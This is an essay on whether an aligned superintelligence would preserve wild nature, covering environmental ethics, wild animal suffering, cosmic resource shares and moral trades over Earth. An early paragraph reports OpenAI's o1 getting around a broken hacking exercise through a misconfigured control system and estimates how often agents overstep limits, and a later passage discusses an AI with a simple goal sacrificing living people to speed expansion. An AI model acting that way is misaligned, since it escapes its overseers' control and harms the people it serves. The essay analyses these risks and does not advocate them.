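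Anthropic deliberately leaves such questions open because it expects good judgement to handle new situations better than a long list of rules. That is sensible if Claude has learned the right concepts. In case it hasn't, Anthropic tells Claude to give the highest priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, above its own view of what is ethical, since current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. People could then correct a model that misjudged the value of wetlands, but this would protect the wetlands only if people noticed in time and wanted them back.

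An agent may also overstep much clearer limits than these. OpenAI's o1 did so when it got around a broken hacking exercise through a badly configured control system. If an agent broke a limit in just 1 percent of its tasks, and the tasks were independent, it would be more likely than not to commit at least one violation in 69 tasks. A guardian would make far more decisions than that, so it would need other systems to catch its violations while the damage was still reversible.

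## Would an AI that served human values keep nature as it is?

If a superintelligence understood exactly what people meant and never overstepped its instructions, whether it kept the Amazon would depend on what people wanted. Some people think nature matters for its own sake. Some think the suffering of wild animals is a reason to change nature. Many want to live on a planet with forests and birds. Many people hold all three views, which causes little trouble as long as nobody can redesign a rainforest.

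### Nature for its own sake

Leopold (1949) argues in *The Land Ethic* that ethics has expanded before and should expand again to cover soils, waters, plants and animals. He illustrates the earlier expansion with Odysseus, who hanged a dozen slave girls when he came home from Troy. Nobody in his time asked whether this was wrong, because the girls were his property. Under Leopold's proposed ethic, people would still use the land, but other species would have a right to continue existing and, "at least in spots", to do so in a natural state.

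Leopold argued largely that self-interest protects too little. In 1933, Wisconsin farmers got free labour and machinery in return for using topsoil-saving methods for five years. Afterwards, they kept only the methods that made them money. Leopold doubted that more than 5 percent of Wisconsin's 22,000 native plant and animal species had any economic use. An AI that served only people's economic interests would therefore have a direct reason to keep at most about 1,100 of them.

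Leopold also thought that the useful species depended on the rest, and that people who try to master nature fail because they never know what makes it work. This is a good reason for people to be careful, but a weaker one for a superintelligence, which might know what makes a forest work and find substitutes for whatever it removed. The case for keeping the other species would then depend on the claim that they have a right to exist, without support from self-interest.

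The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) describes a problem the philosopher J. Baird Callicott faced when he took Leopold's ethic literally. If only the health of the whole community of living things matters, and culling deer improves it, then culling people might too. The philosopher Tom Regan called this "environmental fascism". Callicott later put duties to human communities first, unless nature had the stronger interest at stake. An AI following this revised version might clear a wood to feed people but not to build a golf course.

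Holmes Rolston III argues that a species usually matters more than its individual members. He says it would be wrong to wipe out a rare butterfly to raise the price of specimens that collectors already own, and most people would probably agree. Rolston's reason is that the natural processes that produce species deserve an almost religious respect. Those processes also destroy species, so respect for them gives a guardian a reason not to kill off the butterfly, but no clear reason to keep it alive for a million years.

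### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man alive after a catastrophe painlessly killing every animal and plant he can. No other person is left for him to harm, yet he seems to be doing something wrong. Routley used the case to challenge the principle that people may do as they wish provided they do not harm others or irreparably harm themselves. Lamb (2018) argues in *The Last Man* that if the man does wrong, the principle is false, but it does not follow that trees have rights or even intrinsic value, which means value as ends and not only as means. His wrong could instead be vandalism, which he would also commit if he spent his last days smashing statues.

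Lamb traces the idea back to G. E. Moore, who thought in 1903 that it was better for a beautiful world to exist than a heap of filth, even if nobody would ever see either. By 1912 he had changed his mind, and held that nothing seems good in itself unless it contains some feeling. By that standard, a forest could be good in itself if it were full of monkeys, but probably not if it contained only trees.

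An aligned AI might face a choice like the last man's if everyone moved to other planets or into digital worlds and nobody visited the Amazon any more. People who condemn the last man would presumably want the AI to leave the forest standing. But the last man gains nothing from destroying nature, whereas the AI might use the land to support billions of people. The belief that pointless destruction is wrong therefore doesn't settle whether the AI should clear the forest.

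An AI serving human values could preserve nature for nature's sake if enough people wanted it to. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, set out the reasoning that might make it seem that such an AI could protect nature only for people's benefit: values depend on what valuers prefer, what valuers prefer depends on their interests, and valuers are human, so values depend on human interests. They accept that the conclusion follows but reject the premises. The second premise is easy to doubt, because someone who leaves money in a will to protect a reserve they have never visited prefers something that does them no good.

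### Would a perfect copy do?

An AI might offer to use the land and restore it afterwards. Supporters of sand mining made a similar offer in the 1970s for Australia's Fraser Island, now called K'gari. An official inquiry concluded that even if every plant grew back, the impression of a wild island would be permanently lost.

In *Faking Nature*, Elliot tries to show that preferring original nature to a perfect copy is more than sentiment. Someone who expects a Vermeer and receives a replica has good reason to be disappointed, even if no expert could tell the two apart, because the replica has the wrong history. If a thief secretly swapped the paintings, the owner would lose something without knowing it. Elliot thinks a rebuilt forest also lacks the right history. If so, a superintelligence that burned down a rainforest would do some lasting damage even if it could rebuild the forest perfectly,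 and side-effect penalties based on reversibility would miss that damage.

Elliot claims only that a promise to restore mined land doesn't make up for the whole loss. He grants that disease is bad even though it is natural, that turning barren land into something richer can be good, and that other considerations might justify a mine.

Light (2009), in *Contrefaire l’art ou contrefaire la nature*, objects that forgery is the wrong comparison for much restoration. A company that promises to replant a forest as an excuse for felling it is something like a forger, but people who replant a forest that somebody else felled are more like conservators cleaning a damaged painting. Light imagines a restored wood that has become a corridor for endangered animals between two reserves, and argues that bulldozing it and planting another would be wrong, though there would be little wrong with this if the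 wood were only a fake. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes the criticism, which applies to Elliot, that people who say human interference lowers nature's value have simply assumed that naturalness is valuable.

Elliot says that putting a boundary round a national park does not turn the forest inside into an artefact, because its history continues unbroken. Preventing damage is different from repairing it. By that standard, a sunshade would be acceptable, but breeding reef fish from frozen eggs to stop them evolving would not. But after an AI had spent a hundred million years deflecting asteroids and preventing ice ages, nearly every living thing would owe its existence to the AI's decisions. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out the paradox that people may have to use their power over nature to keep some of it outside their power. A machine that decided which ice ages to allow would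 be harder to forget about than a park fence.

### Are most wild lives bad?

If a pair of cod produces ten million young and the population stays steady, on average two of the young survive to breed. Nearly all the rest starve or get eaten, most of them very early. The philosopher Oscar Horta argues from facts like these that suffering dominates nature, and that people should help wild animals where they can, as they would help humans in the same position. It seems odd to pity a dog with maggots in a wound but not a deer with the same injury.

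How much suffering there is depends partly on how one counts. Suppose that ten million young cod have one bad hour each and die, while two survive for ten fairly good years each. That makes ten million bad hours against about 175,000 good ones. Suppose also that a pair of frogs has 1,000 tadpoles, of which two survive for five good years each and the rest have one bad hour each and die. Most of the lives are still short and bad, but there are almost 90 good hours for every bad one. And if newly hatched cod feel nothing, which may well be true, nearly all the cod's bad hours disappear.

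In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used a model of evolution to work out whether animals suffer more than they enjoy. Feelings use up an animal's resources, Ng reasoned, so evolution should produce them using as few of those resources as possible. He concluded that because most animals fail to reproduce, suffering would exceed enjoyment. In 2019 Ng and Zach Groff found a mistake in the model and showed that, once it was corrected, either suffering or enjoyment could predominate.

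A simplified model shows why. Suppose an animal breeds with probability *p* and feels enjoyment *E* if it succeeds and suffering *S* if it fails. To keep the animal trying, *E* + *S* has to reach some fixed size. If a feeling of strength *x* costs the animal *x*^*k*, where *k* is more than 1, the cheapest combination gives

total suffering / total enjoyment = ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^((*k* − 2)/(*k* − 1))

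Failure is more common than success, so evolution saves resources by making failure hurt less than success pleases. Whether total suffering exceeds total enjoyment depends on the size of that difference, which varies with *k*, a value nobody has measured. When one animal in a hundred breeds, total suffering is about ten times total enjoyment if *k* is 3, the two are equal if *k* is 2, and enjoyment is 99 times suffering if *k* is 1.5.

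Groff adds that the correction does not show that enjoyment outweighs suffering. But many writers had relied on the 1995 result, often through several sources that all traced back to it, so the belief that nature is mostly misery had less support than it seemed to have.

Browning and Veit (2023) argue in *Positive wild animal welfare* that wild animals may often have much better lives than people assume. Some of their reasons, as summarised in Faunalytics' *Wild Animals Can Live Positive Lives*, are that many predators kill quickly and that shock can numb an injured animal's pain. These reasons apply more to animals killed by predators than to those that starve or carry parasites for months. Browning and Veit's main conclusion is that until researchers can measure how wild animals feel, both sides of the debate have only intuitions to rely on. A superintelligence might be able to measure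 this, but it would first have to know which animals feel anything.

### Redesigning ecosystems

If most wild animals turned out to have bad lives, people might ask an AI to change them. The philosopher David Pearce proposes using genetic engineering and fertility control to redesign whole ecosystems so that animals no longer suffer. Predators would be changed so that they stopped hunting, or would gradually die out. The best argument for this is that people don't usually excuse suffering, such as that caused by smallpox, just because it is natural. An AI that could easily spare a zebra from being eaten alive would need a reason not to.

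Removing one kind of suffering can easily cause another. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, where nothing hunted them. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had stripped the island of most of its lichen. Only 42 survived the next winter. Pearce's proposal includes fertility control for this reason, but it would have to work on mice, fish and insects as well as reindeer. Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?* reports critics' warning that interventions on this scale would be dangerously unpredictable.

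The warning is convincing as long as people are in charge, but a superintelligence could start with one small island, watch it for a century, and stop if it still could not predict the results. A more lasting objection is that ending predation would change the savanna itself. Gazelles evolved to run fast because predators ate the slower ones, and grazing animals use the land differently when they have something to fear. Someone who wants to keep the existing biosphere can accept botfly larvae that inject an anaesthetic, but probably not tame lions and contraceptives, however happy the animals are.

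### What people choose to keep

People often fail to protect nature because they can't afford to. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that better technology could solve that problem, but argue that people would still be selective about what they preserved, because their wish to conserve is mixed with their other values and they find some parts of nature horrible. They also think an AI is unlikely to have a humanlike wish to preserve things at all. Even if it did, they argue, it might alter people, perhaps by removing loneliness or music, as people might alter screwworms so that they no longer eat live flesh.

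People have already chosen to eradicate the screwworm fly from much of its range, mainly to protect cattle, and hardly anyone campaigned to save it. From the 1950s, American officials bred and released enormous numbers of sterilised flies, whose matings produced no young. By 2006 they and their partners had cleared the insect from all of North America and most of Central America, though it has since spread back into Mexico.

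A superintelligence could protect people from malaria without eliminating any mosquito species. Only a few dozen of the roughly 3,500 species carry human malaria, and it could leave even those alive if it had a perfect vaccine or eliminated the parasite. Better technology therefore makes it easier for people to live alongside dangerous species.

It's different when the victims are wild animals. Today nobody can do much about a botfly in a monkey, so leaving it there is hardly a decision. Once an AI could stop botflies, people would have to decide whether it should. They could end up changing a great deal of nature, since by some estimates around 40 percent of known animal species are parasites. Many of these live on insects or worms that may feel nothing, so the changes might involve far fewer species than that, but they would still involve many more than a few kinds of fly.

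### A living Earth, and a real Sun

People want to live on Earth and would tell their AI to look after it, so this philosophy may not matter much. The argument needs no theory of intrinsic value, and nearly everyone accepts its premise. Its weakness is the one Leopold saw in the farmers. People can be content in a countryside that has lost most of its species, as the inhabitants of England are. A wish for green surroundings protects parks and songbirds better than it protects swamps or soil fungi.

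Jessica Taylor's *On Eating the Sun* (2025) predicts that machines will take apart most of the Sun within 10,000 years, because it holds nearly all the matter and energy within four light years and both are useful for building computers. Taylor expects that rival powers would do this to keep up with each other, and that even a cautious, coordinated civilisation without rivals would do it, since it could convert the machines to some other use later. Taylor does not say that the result would be good.

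The date looks too early. Lifting half the Sun's mass would take as much energy as the Sun now emits in about 16 million years. To finish in 10,000 years, the machines would need roughly 1,600 times the Sun's present output, which they could perhaps get by fusing some of the hydrogen they had lifted. If even a tenth of that energy became waste heat, it would equal the output of 160 extra Suns, and Earth would need extraordinary shielding. A civilisation that wanted to keep Earth habitable would have to go much more slowly, which would also give people more time to object.

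Several commenters on the essay expect the public to object. One expects any democracy to leave the Sun alone, because no majority would vote to destroy the planet it lived on, and adds that the cultures keenest to raise children on Earth will have the most children. Others answer that the public often opposes things that turn out well, such as denser housing, and that nobody's daily life would need to change, because the builders could light Earth with an artificial sun that looked like the real one and used less than a billionth of its output.

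The replica is like Elliot's Vermeer on a much larger scale, so people who care about the history of what they see might refuse it. A practical reason to refuse is that somebody would have to keep repairing an artificial Sun for billions of years, while the real one needs no maintenance in that time.

One commenter finds both options horrifying, because leaving the Sun alone would also mean a loss. This commenter estimates that a two-year delay in spreading through the universe would put 0.00000004 percent of it, or about 200 galaxies, permanently out of reach. The percentage is reasonable, but it amounts to about eight galaxies if some 20 billion sizeable ones are within reach. Either figure matters only if sparing the Sun would cause a delay. Another commenter points out that a civilisation could use nearby stars instead, or a thousandth of the Sun's mass, and lose very little time.

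One compromise would be for machines to remove two thirds of the Sun's mass, leaving a dim red star that would burn for hundreds of billions of years, and use mirrors to give Earth enough light. Someone else in the discussion calls it environmentalist to dismantle the Sun as soon as possible, because machines could later put the hydrogen back, whereas hydrogen that the Sun burns can't be recovered. The reply was that environmentalism means letting nature take its course, whether or not the alternative is reversible. Elliot would probably agree with the reply.

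The prediction about voting also depends on who votes. If a million people each ran 10,000 digital copies of themselves, and each copy had a vote, the ten billion copies would outnumber everyone now alive. They would not need a biosphere, though they might still feel attached to one.

### Would a good future for people be good for animals?

In March 2026, participants in an online debate discussed whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches people at nearly every mental task, would probably go well for animals if it went well for humans. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at Wild Animal Initiative, put the chance at about 30 percent.

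The figure depends on two definitions. AGI goes well for humans if they end up at least as well off as they are now. It goes well for animals, including simulated ones, if the ratio of their good experiences to their bad ones becomes meaningfully higher than today's and good experiences outweigh bad. Keeping nature exactly as it is would almost certainly fail the second definition, because wild animals vastly outnumber farmed ones and the ratio would barely move even if all animal farming stopped. Because the 30 percent is a guess about animal welfare, a future that replaced every jungle with a well-run park could still meet the definition.

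Eckerström Liedholm starts from 50 percent, the estimate one might make with no information, and then finds mostly reasons for pessimism. The most likely good outcome for people is an AI with roughly the values of an average person today, and those values permit factory farming. If AGI arrives within 25 years, they will have little time to improve and might then become permanent. A review of about 70 ethical guidelines for AI found only two that explicitly mentioned animal welfare, though Anthropic's constitution for Claude has since added a reference to it. However, cheap cultured meat might end animal farming regardless of people's values. Eckerström Liedholm spent a few days on the estimate and is very uncertain about it, so the reasons are more useful than the number.

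Other people writing about AI and animals are more hopeful. Some argue that future people will have better uses for distant planets than covering them with jungle, so most of the universe will hold whatever people enjoy, and wild animals will be a tiny part of it. That would leave room for a preserved Earth, but it isn't a reason to preserve it. A less comfortable argument is that people who love nature are more likely than a hostile AI to spread it to other planets. If wild lives are mostly bad, this would enormously increase suffering, and even a small chance of it could outweigh everything else.

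### What surveys can tell an AI

An AI that simply followed public opinion would get little guidance on whether to keep nature as it is. The surveys that Eckerström Liedholm cites find that people have some moral concern for wild animals, though less for those they regard as pests, such as rats, or find hard to relate to, such as flies. People also somewhat support helping wild animals in certain narrow ways. These attitudes may not extend to changing nature on a large scale for the animals' sake.

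People's actions are consistent with this. Since the late 1970s European governments have scattered baits containing rabies vaccine for wild foxes, and have eliminated the disease from most of western Europe. Few people objected on the grounds that rabies was natural. But the vaccine also protected people and their dogs, and the foxes went on hunting, so approval of the baits is weak evidence of whether the same people would want an AI to stop foxes killing rabbits.

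Opinions about today's choices also don't show what people would want if the choices were different. Someone may oppose intervention because they expect it to go wrong, and change their mind once an AI could make it work. Another person may oppose it because they want part of the world free of human management, and they would object more strongly as the AI became more capable. Both would give the same answer to a survey that asked only whether they approve.

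### Whose wishes, and when?

Brian Kateman, who campaigns for people to eat fewer animal products, argues in the Los Angeles Times article *The real AI nightmare* that AI should serve every being that can feel pleasure or pain. He accepts that this might mean destroying "nonessential ecosystems" to reduce suffering. An AI with human values might preserve the Amazon because people love it, while one that counted every animal equally might destroy it if the animals' lives there were bad enough.

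Counting every animal equally could also be terrible for people. Eckerström Liedholm mentions the danger of a "tyranny of the tiny", in which an AI cares so much about vast numbers of small creatures, such as the copepods that drift in the sea, that it gives humanity almost no weight. Leaving animals out altogether is also hard to defend. Routley and Routley went through dozens of features that supposedly set humans apart, including reason, language and a sense of humour. They argued that each one either excludes some people, such as infants, or includes some animals, or gives no reason for treating everyone without it as a mere tool. One can reject treating animals as mere tools and still give a person more weight than a copepod.

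Even if only people counted, an AI would have to choose between what they want now and what they would want after more thought. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had reasoned further, wherever those wishes agreed. Nobody knows how to build this. Such an AI might protect obscure soil fungi, but it might also conclude that people who understood botfly larvae would not keep them. Present wishes are easier to find out, but an AI that followed them would leave people living with decisions based on what they happened to believe when it was built.

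Those people would also be a very small group compared with the later generations who had no say. If the population stayed at eight billion and everyone lived for 80 years, 100 trillion people would be born in the next million years, or about 12,500 for each person alive now.

This is a reason for the AI to do nothing drastic at first. If it leaves lions wild, later generations could still decide to tame them. If it tames them, later generations could get back only a copy of the wild ones, and some people would agree with Elliot that a copy is not the same. But if most wild lives are bad, each century of study means another century of suffering for an enormous number of animals. The AI could shorten the delay by first finding out which animals can suffer and how much, since the answer would be useful even to people who disagree about almost everything else here.

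## What does a preserved Earth cost or rule out among good futures?

If people leave wild nature alone while they decide what to do with it, they give up other uses of the planet for now. How much they lose depends on how good the alternatives are and on how many futures would count as very good.

### How narrow is the target?

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill for the research group Forethought, argues that near-best futures are a narrow target. It calls a future a eutopia if it achieves at least 90 percent of the value of the best future humanity could realistically hope for, and mostly great if it achieves at least half. It measures value by comparing gambles, so someone who prefers a coin toss between the best future and extinction to a guaranteed pleasant future must think the pleasant one is less than half as good as the best.

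The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace and do almost anything they like. Earth is "an untrammelled natural paradise", and animals suffer very little. Even this future might lose most of the possible value, and the people living in it might never notice. They might build only a tiny fraction of what they could, treat digital minds as property, or base their society on a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well.

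A simple model shows how one flaw can remove most of a future's value. Suppose a future's value is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future scores 1/32, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, while one better than 99.9 percent of them scores 0.48. If 0.48 is the best anyone can hope for, only about 1.5 percent of futures are mostly great. These results depend heavily on the factors being independent, as does the calculation with twenty requirements for a healthy biosphere.

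Not every moral view calculates value by multiplying, but Forethought argues that most plausible views still make the target narrow. Total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, would say that a perfect society filling the Milky Way had achieved one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Others think there is a limit to how much good a future can contain. If that limit applies to the whole universe, which may hold countless other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that each extra galaxy still adds about as much as the last.

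The target is also narrow if the limit applies only to what humanity adds, and good and bad things count separately. One flourishing solar system might then achieve most of the possible good, but one miserable solar system among 10²² could cancel that good. On this view, preserving Earth could make the future much worse, even though it uses almost no resources. Earth has perhaps ten quintillion insects, and if they suffer, it might contain more misery than the rest of a carefully designed universe.

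If people subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit on value, many different futures count as nearly ideal. Forethought finds this method implausible. If good and bad exactly cancelled across millions of galaxies, the method would rate the whole no better than extinction, but adding one happy solar system would make it nearly ideal.

That objection is fair to raise against one formula, but it is weaker evidence about what people value. Forethought considers only views that can compare any two futures and rank gambles consistently, and many people have no such view. Most people would probably choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a coin toss between extinction and the best future. By Forethought's measure, they therefore think that utopia is at least half as good as the best future. Forethought also admits that its conclusion isn't intuitively obvious.

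### Why a narrow target can still be hit

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the same two authors, argues that a very good future could still be likely even if few possible futures are very good. Very few ways of shaping metal make an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers wanted to fly. Few possible genomes produce wings, but natural selection has produced them several times.

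Natural selection favored wings because they helped the animals that had them. Living ecosystems would help machines much less if the machines could find substitutes for them, so selection among machines is unlikely to preserve a biosphere by itself. Preservation would need someone who wants it and has the power to achieve it.

Forethought doubts that most people will come to agree on what the best future is, even with superintelligent advisers. People may reason from different starting points, or dislike the conclusions and ignore them. MacAskill guesses that, if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5 to 10 percent of its possible value. Preserving Earth requires less agreement. People who love forests for religious, aesthetic or scientific reasons can all ask an AI to keep the same forest, even if they disagree about distant galaxies.

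### Four futures

A preserved biosphere is neither necessary nor sufficient for a very good future on most moral views. The common-sense utopia has both a living Earth and happy people, but its description may contain a conflict. Predators still kill their prey on an untrammelled Earth, so if animals hardly suffer, someone has probably redesigned their ecosystems. A total utilitarian would also object that the rest of the universe is being wasted.

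Suppose that every reef and forest survives while, around other stars, trillions of digital workers hate their lives and cannot stop working. Someone who cared only about ecosystems would have no objection, but almost everyone else would call this future a catastrophe despite the preserved Earth.

Or people might choose to move into space habitats and digital worlds, take the animals they love with them, and let machines turn Earth into computers that support far more happy lives. Someone who thinks only experiences matter could consider this nearly ideal, but Leopold, Rolston and Elliot would each see a terrible loss. If we multiply nature's value by the value of everything else, as in the toy case of industry and wild land, this whole future is worth almost nothing.

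In the fourth case, machines strip Earth to build factories full of suffering digital workers. This outcome is bad on nearly every moral view, though someone who thinks wild animals' lives are mostly miserable would count the end of those lives as a small gain.

A living Earth would still be a hopeful sign. An AI that destroyed it without asking anyone would probably ignore people's other wishes too.

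### Earth's share of what people could reach

Earth has about 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the Sun's mass. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a civilisation travelling at close to the speed of light could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. They contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, with an average of half the Sun's mass. (*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) gives a rougher figure of 1 to 10 billion galaxies, or somewhat more with dwarf galaxies.) If there are 10²² stars, Earth's share of the mass is

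3 × 10⁻⁶ / (0.5 × 10²²) = 6 × 10⁻²⁸

Delay also puts galaxies out of reach, because space is expanding. The region that people could affect is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and that radius shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so a year's delay loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of the volume. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion and puts the loss at three galaxies a year, so a two-year delay would lose far fewer than the 200 galaxies that the commenter on *On Eating the Sun* suggested.

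| What people set aside | Share of reachable matter | Delay that would lose the same share |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 6 × 10⁻²⁸ | A tenth of a billionth of a second |
| The solar system | 2 × 10⁻²² | 30 millionths of a second |
| The Milky Way | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Three months |

If a civilisation can reach other galaxies, almost everything it would lose by preserving Earth therefore comes from the delay to its expansion. Redwood Research makes the same point about keeping people alive, which it thinks would probably cause less than a month's delay. A month's delay would lose about a quarter of one galaxy. Redwood Research expects preserving Earth to take more resources than keeping people alive, but does not estimate the delay. Its estimate that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of all resources is consistent with Ord's figures as long as the delay is less than five years. A century's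 delay to survey ecosystems and move heavy industry off Earth would lose about 300 galaxies, or one part in 50 million, which is twenty times Redwood Research's upper estimate.

If ships travelled at only a tenth of the speed of light, people could reach about a thousandth as much matter, but a year's delay would still lose roughly the same fraction of it. Setting aside the whole Milky Way would then give up as much matter as a delay of about 250 years. Each year's delay could lose a larger fraction if other civilisations were competing for the same matter. If they were a billion light years away and expanding at nearly the speed of light, each year's delay would give them about one part in 300 million of what people could otherwise have had.

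Earth is also a much larger share of the material available at the start. It has just over half the mass of the four rocky planets, so a civilisation confined to the solar system would give up a lot of convenient rock by sparing it. Mercury alone has enough material for a Dyson swarm, but a civilisation that wanted to build more might be tempted to use Earth long before it reached another galaxy.

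For people alive today, a delay in medical progress may matter more than lost galaxies. About 60 million people die each year, so if protecting ecosystems delayed good treatments for ageing and disease by a month, millions more people could die. But medical research needs far less energy and land than an industrial expansion across the solar system, so people could limit heavy industry on Earth and still let the research go ahead.

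Preservation would also take up space that people want for themselves. Farming covers nearly half of the world's habitable land. People could return much of it to nature if they made their food in other ways, but someone who loves a family farm might not accept a farm in orbit as a replacement, even if it were better.

### Fractions or lives?

Losing three galaxies a year sounds trivial as a fraction, but it could mean losing an enormous number of possible lives. *The Astronomical Sacrifice Dilemma* uses the number of lives to argue that even an aligned AI might sacrifice everyone on Earth. It cites Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling the local supercluster wastes enough energy to support 10²⁹ digital lives. By that count, a delay of 10⁻¹⁹ seconds loses more possible lives than there are people alive. An AI told to create as much human value as possible might therefore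 take whatever would speed up expansion, including resources that living people need.

Ord's fractions show why speed might be a poor priority even for an AI with that goal. A year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success, or improves what people do in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion. Waiting 50 million years would lose only about 1 percent of the reachable universe. An AI that destroyed Earth to save a month would lose more than it gained if doing so made the project even one part in 60 billion more likely to fail. The attempt would surely create a bigger risk than that, since people would fight back.

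That reply protects Earth only while people can fight back. If nobody could stop the AI, people would be safe only if it had some other reason to spare them, such as a rule against killing living people to make room for possible ones. Most people accept a rule like that, so an AI that served their actual values would not face much of a dilemma. The danger comes from giving an AI a simple goal that leaves the rule out.

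### Preserving first and deciding later

Leaving nature wild for now keeps the choice open but prolongs any suffering there, and some algebra makes it clearer when the wait is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that redesigning nature is right, *S* the harm that a century of avoidable wild suffering would do in that case, and *L* the loss if people redesign nature irreversibly and it turns out to be a mistake. Waiting a century to find out is better than acting at once if

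*p* × *S* < (1 − *p*) × *L*

People who think redesign is as likely to be right as wrong should wait if losing wild nature by mistake would be worse than one more century of its suffering. People who are 90 percent sure that redesign is right should wait only if the loss would be more than nine times as bad as that suffering.

This assumes that a century of research settles the question. If each century has a chance *q* of settling it, the average wait is 1/*q* centuries, and the left side becomes *p* × *S*/*q*. With even chances and *q* at one in ten, waiting makes sense only if the loss would be worse than ten centuries of suffering. So an AI that protects nature but does little to find out how animals feel has a much weaker case for waiting than one that treats the question as urgent. In the meantime, an AI could also make changes that are easy to stop, such as treating a painful disease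 in one valley.

Keeping the options open would also mean rescuing species already headed for extinction, because losing them would leave later generations with fewer choices.

A temporary rule may also become permanent. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty set aside several countries' territorial claims without settling them, and they are still unsettled. A later agreement bans mining there. The main treaty states can call for a review of that agreement from 2048, but a single original government could hold up a change by refusing to ratify it. Whether it is good that one government can do this depends on whether the ban is right.

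A temporary rule for the biosphere could last even longer if an AI enforced it. Forethought warns that the first generation able to fix its values permanently might do so before thinking very hard. Many human groups won their rights partly by protesting and striking, but wild animals cannot organise, a point Forethought makes about chickens. If wild lives are mostly bad, a review of the rule might never come because the animals could not ask for it. A fixed date for the review would help, especially if the AI had to publish what it had learned about animal suffering before then.

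People would also need some promises that don't expire. *Sanctuary for Humans* suggests reserving Earth or the solar system for humans forever, so that people can think about the rest of the universe without fearing for their lives. If a later government could cancel the promise, people would still have good reason to be afraid. But an AI could guarantee people a permanent home and still leave the rules about wildlife, such as how to treat lions, open to change.

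### Trading galaxies for a planet

Perhaps people don't need to agree about what is best. In a moral trade, people with different values make an exchange that each thinks improves the world. In Forethought's example, Annie thinks recycling is very important, while Bob strongly objects to litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping rubbish.

Earth looks ideal for such a trade because some people care about it enormously, while others care mainly about how much they can build. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) propose preserving Earth and its surroundings for existing life and using the rest of the reachable universe to create as much moral value as possible. They mention a similar proposal by Bostrom to set aside the entire Milky Way. Even that would leave total utilitarians with all but one part in 20 billion of what they wanted.

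A small minority could trade for Earth's preservation if others recognised its claim to a share of space. If eight billion people shared 20 billion galaxies equally, each would own two and a half, and a single conservationist could offer two of them in exchange for Earth. But if the galaxies went to whoever arrived first, conservationists who stayed on Earth might have nothing to offer.

Trade works less well between people who want the same thing. Forethought gives the example of two people who value worship but follow different gods, and a third who cares mostly about the environment. Either believer could probably make a better deal with the environmentalist than with the other believer. Similarly, someone who wants wild lions and someone who wants tame ones may both care intensely about the same savanna, and offering either of them a distant galaxy would not help.

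An animal advocate who adds up wellbeing might agree to leave Earth's predators alone in exchange for the galaxy, and fill it with happy animals. One who thinks each zebra has a right to be rescued would refuse, because happy animals elsewhere do nothing for the zebra, which has no say in the deal. This is probably the deepest moral objection to trading over Earth, and better contracts would not remove it.

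Some people also want to preserve much more than Earth. Forethought notes that, from certain environmentalist perspectives, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as a nature reserve. People with this view would see keeping one planet in exchange for billions of galaxies as a defeat. Baum and Owe reject preserving everything because they think a living planet is clearly better than a dead one. Someone who valued untouched barren worlds for their own sake would be no more willing to settle for one planet than a total utilitarian, because both would want the same galaxies.

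### Threats and broken promises

People who would give up two galaxies to preserve Earth might also give them up to stop someone from burning it. Forethought describes how someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless a person who cares about them pays. A threat to destroy a rainforest would work the same way. Conservationists could lose most of what they owned by paying, even if nobody carried out a threat. If people did carry out a few, the suffering might outweigh much of the good that trade had achieved.

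A refusal to give in to threats would discourage them only if everyone believed it, and some people might test it. A law against extortion would be better, but Forethought isn't sure that groups with very different values would agree on one or keep to it. It also says it has not studied threats in much depth. This leaves a large gap in the case for trade, since everyone would learn from an agreement over Earth what conservationists were most afraid to lose.

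The deal would be hard to enforce because conservationists would give up their claims to other galaxies early on, while the others would have to go on sparing Earth for billions of years. Forethought expects superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible, perhaps through AIs built to honour them, but such contracts would work only if the AIs' goals stayed the same. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* argues that a settlement around even one other star would probably start an expansion that led to independent civilisations across the galaxy. Their distant descendants might not feel bound by a promise made on Earth.

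*The Dead Cradle Theory* argues from the history of empires that an agreement to leave Earth alone would probably be unstable, even if the AIs were aligned at first. But an empire spread over billions of galaxies would gain almost nothing by seizing one more planet. The incentive to seize Earth would be strongest early on, when it was still a large part of the available rock, so an agreement that survived the first few centuries might become easier to keep.

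Distance could also help. If conservationists kept the whole Milky Way, an attack from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would take at least 2.5 million years to arrive. They would still have to keep the peace across their own 250 billion stars. A smaller reserve would be easier to police, but its rivals would be much closer.

### Spreading nature to other worlds

Some of the people who most want to preserve nature also want more of it. Baum and Owe cite writers who favour making lifeless planets habitable or spreading Earth's life through space. If Earth were lost, life could continue on other worlds. And if a wild ecosystem is good in itself, a million might be much better than one.

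If wild lives are mostly bad, spreading them could do far more harm than preserving Earth would. Seeding one planet for every ten thousand stars in the Milky Way would create 25 million new biospheres. If preserving Earth raised the chance of this by one in a million, the expected number of additional biospheres would be 25. Nobody knows whether preservation would raise the chance. It might instead lower it by satisfying people's wish for wilderness.

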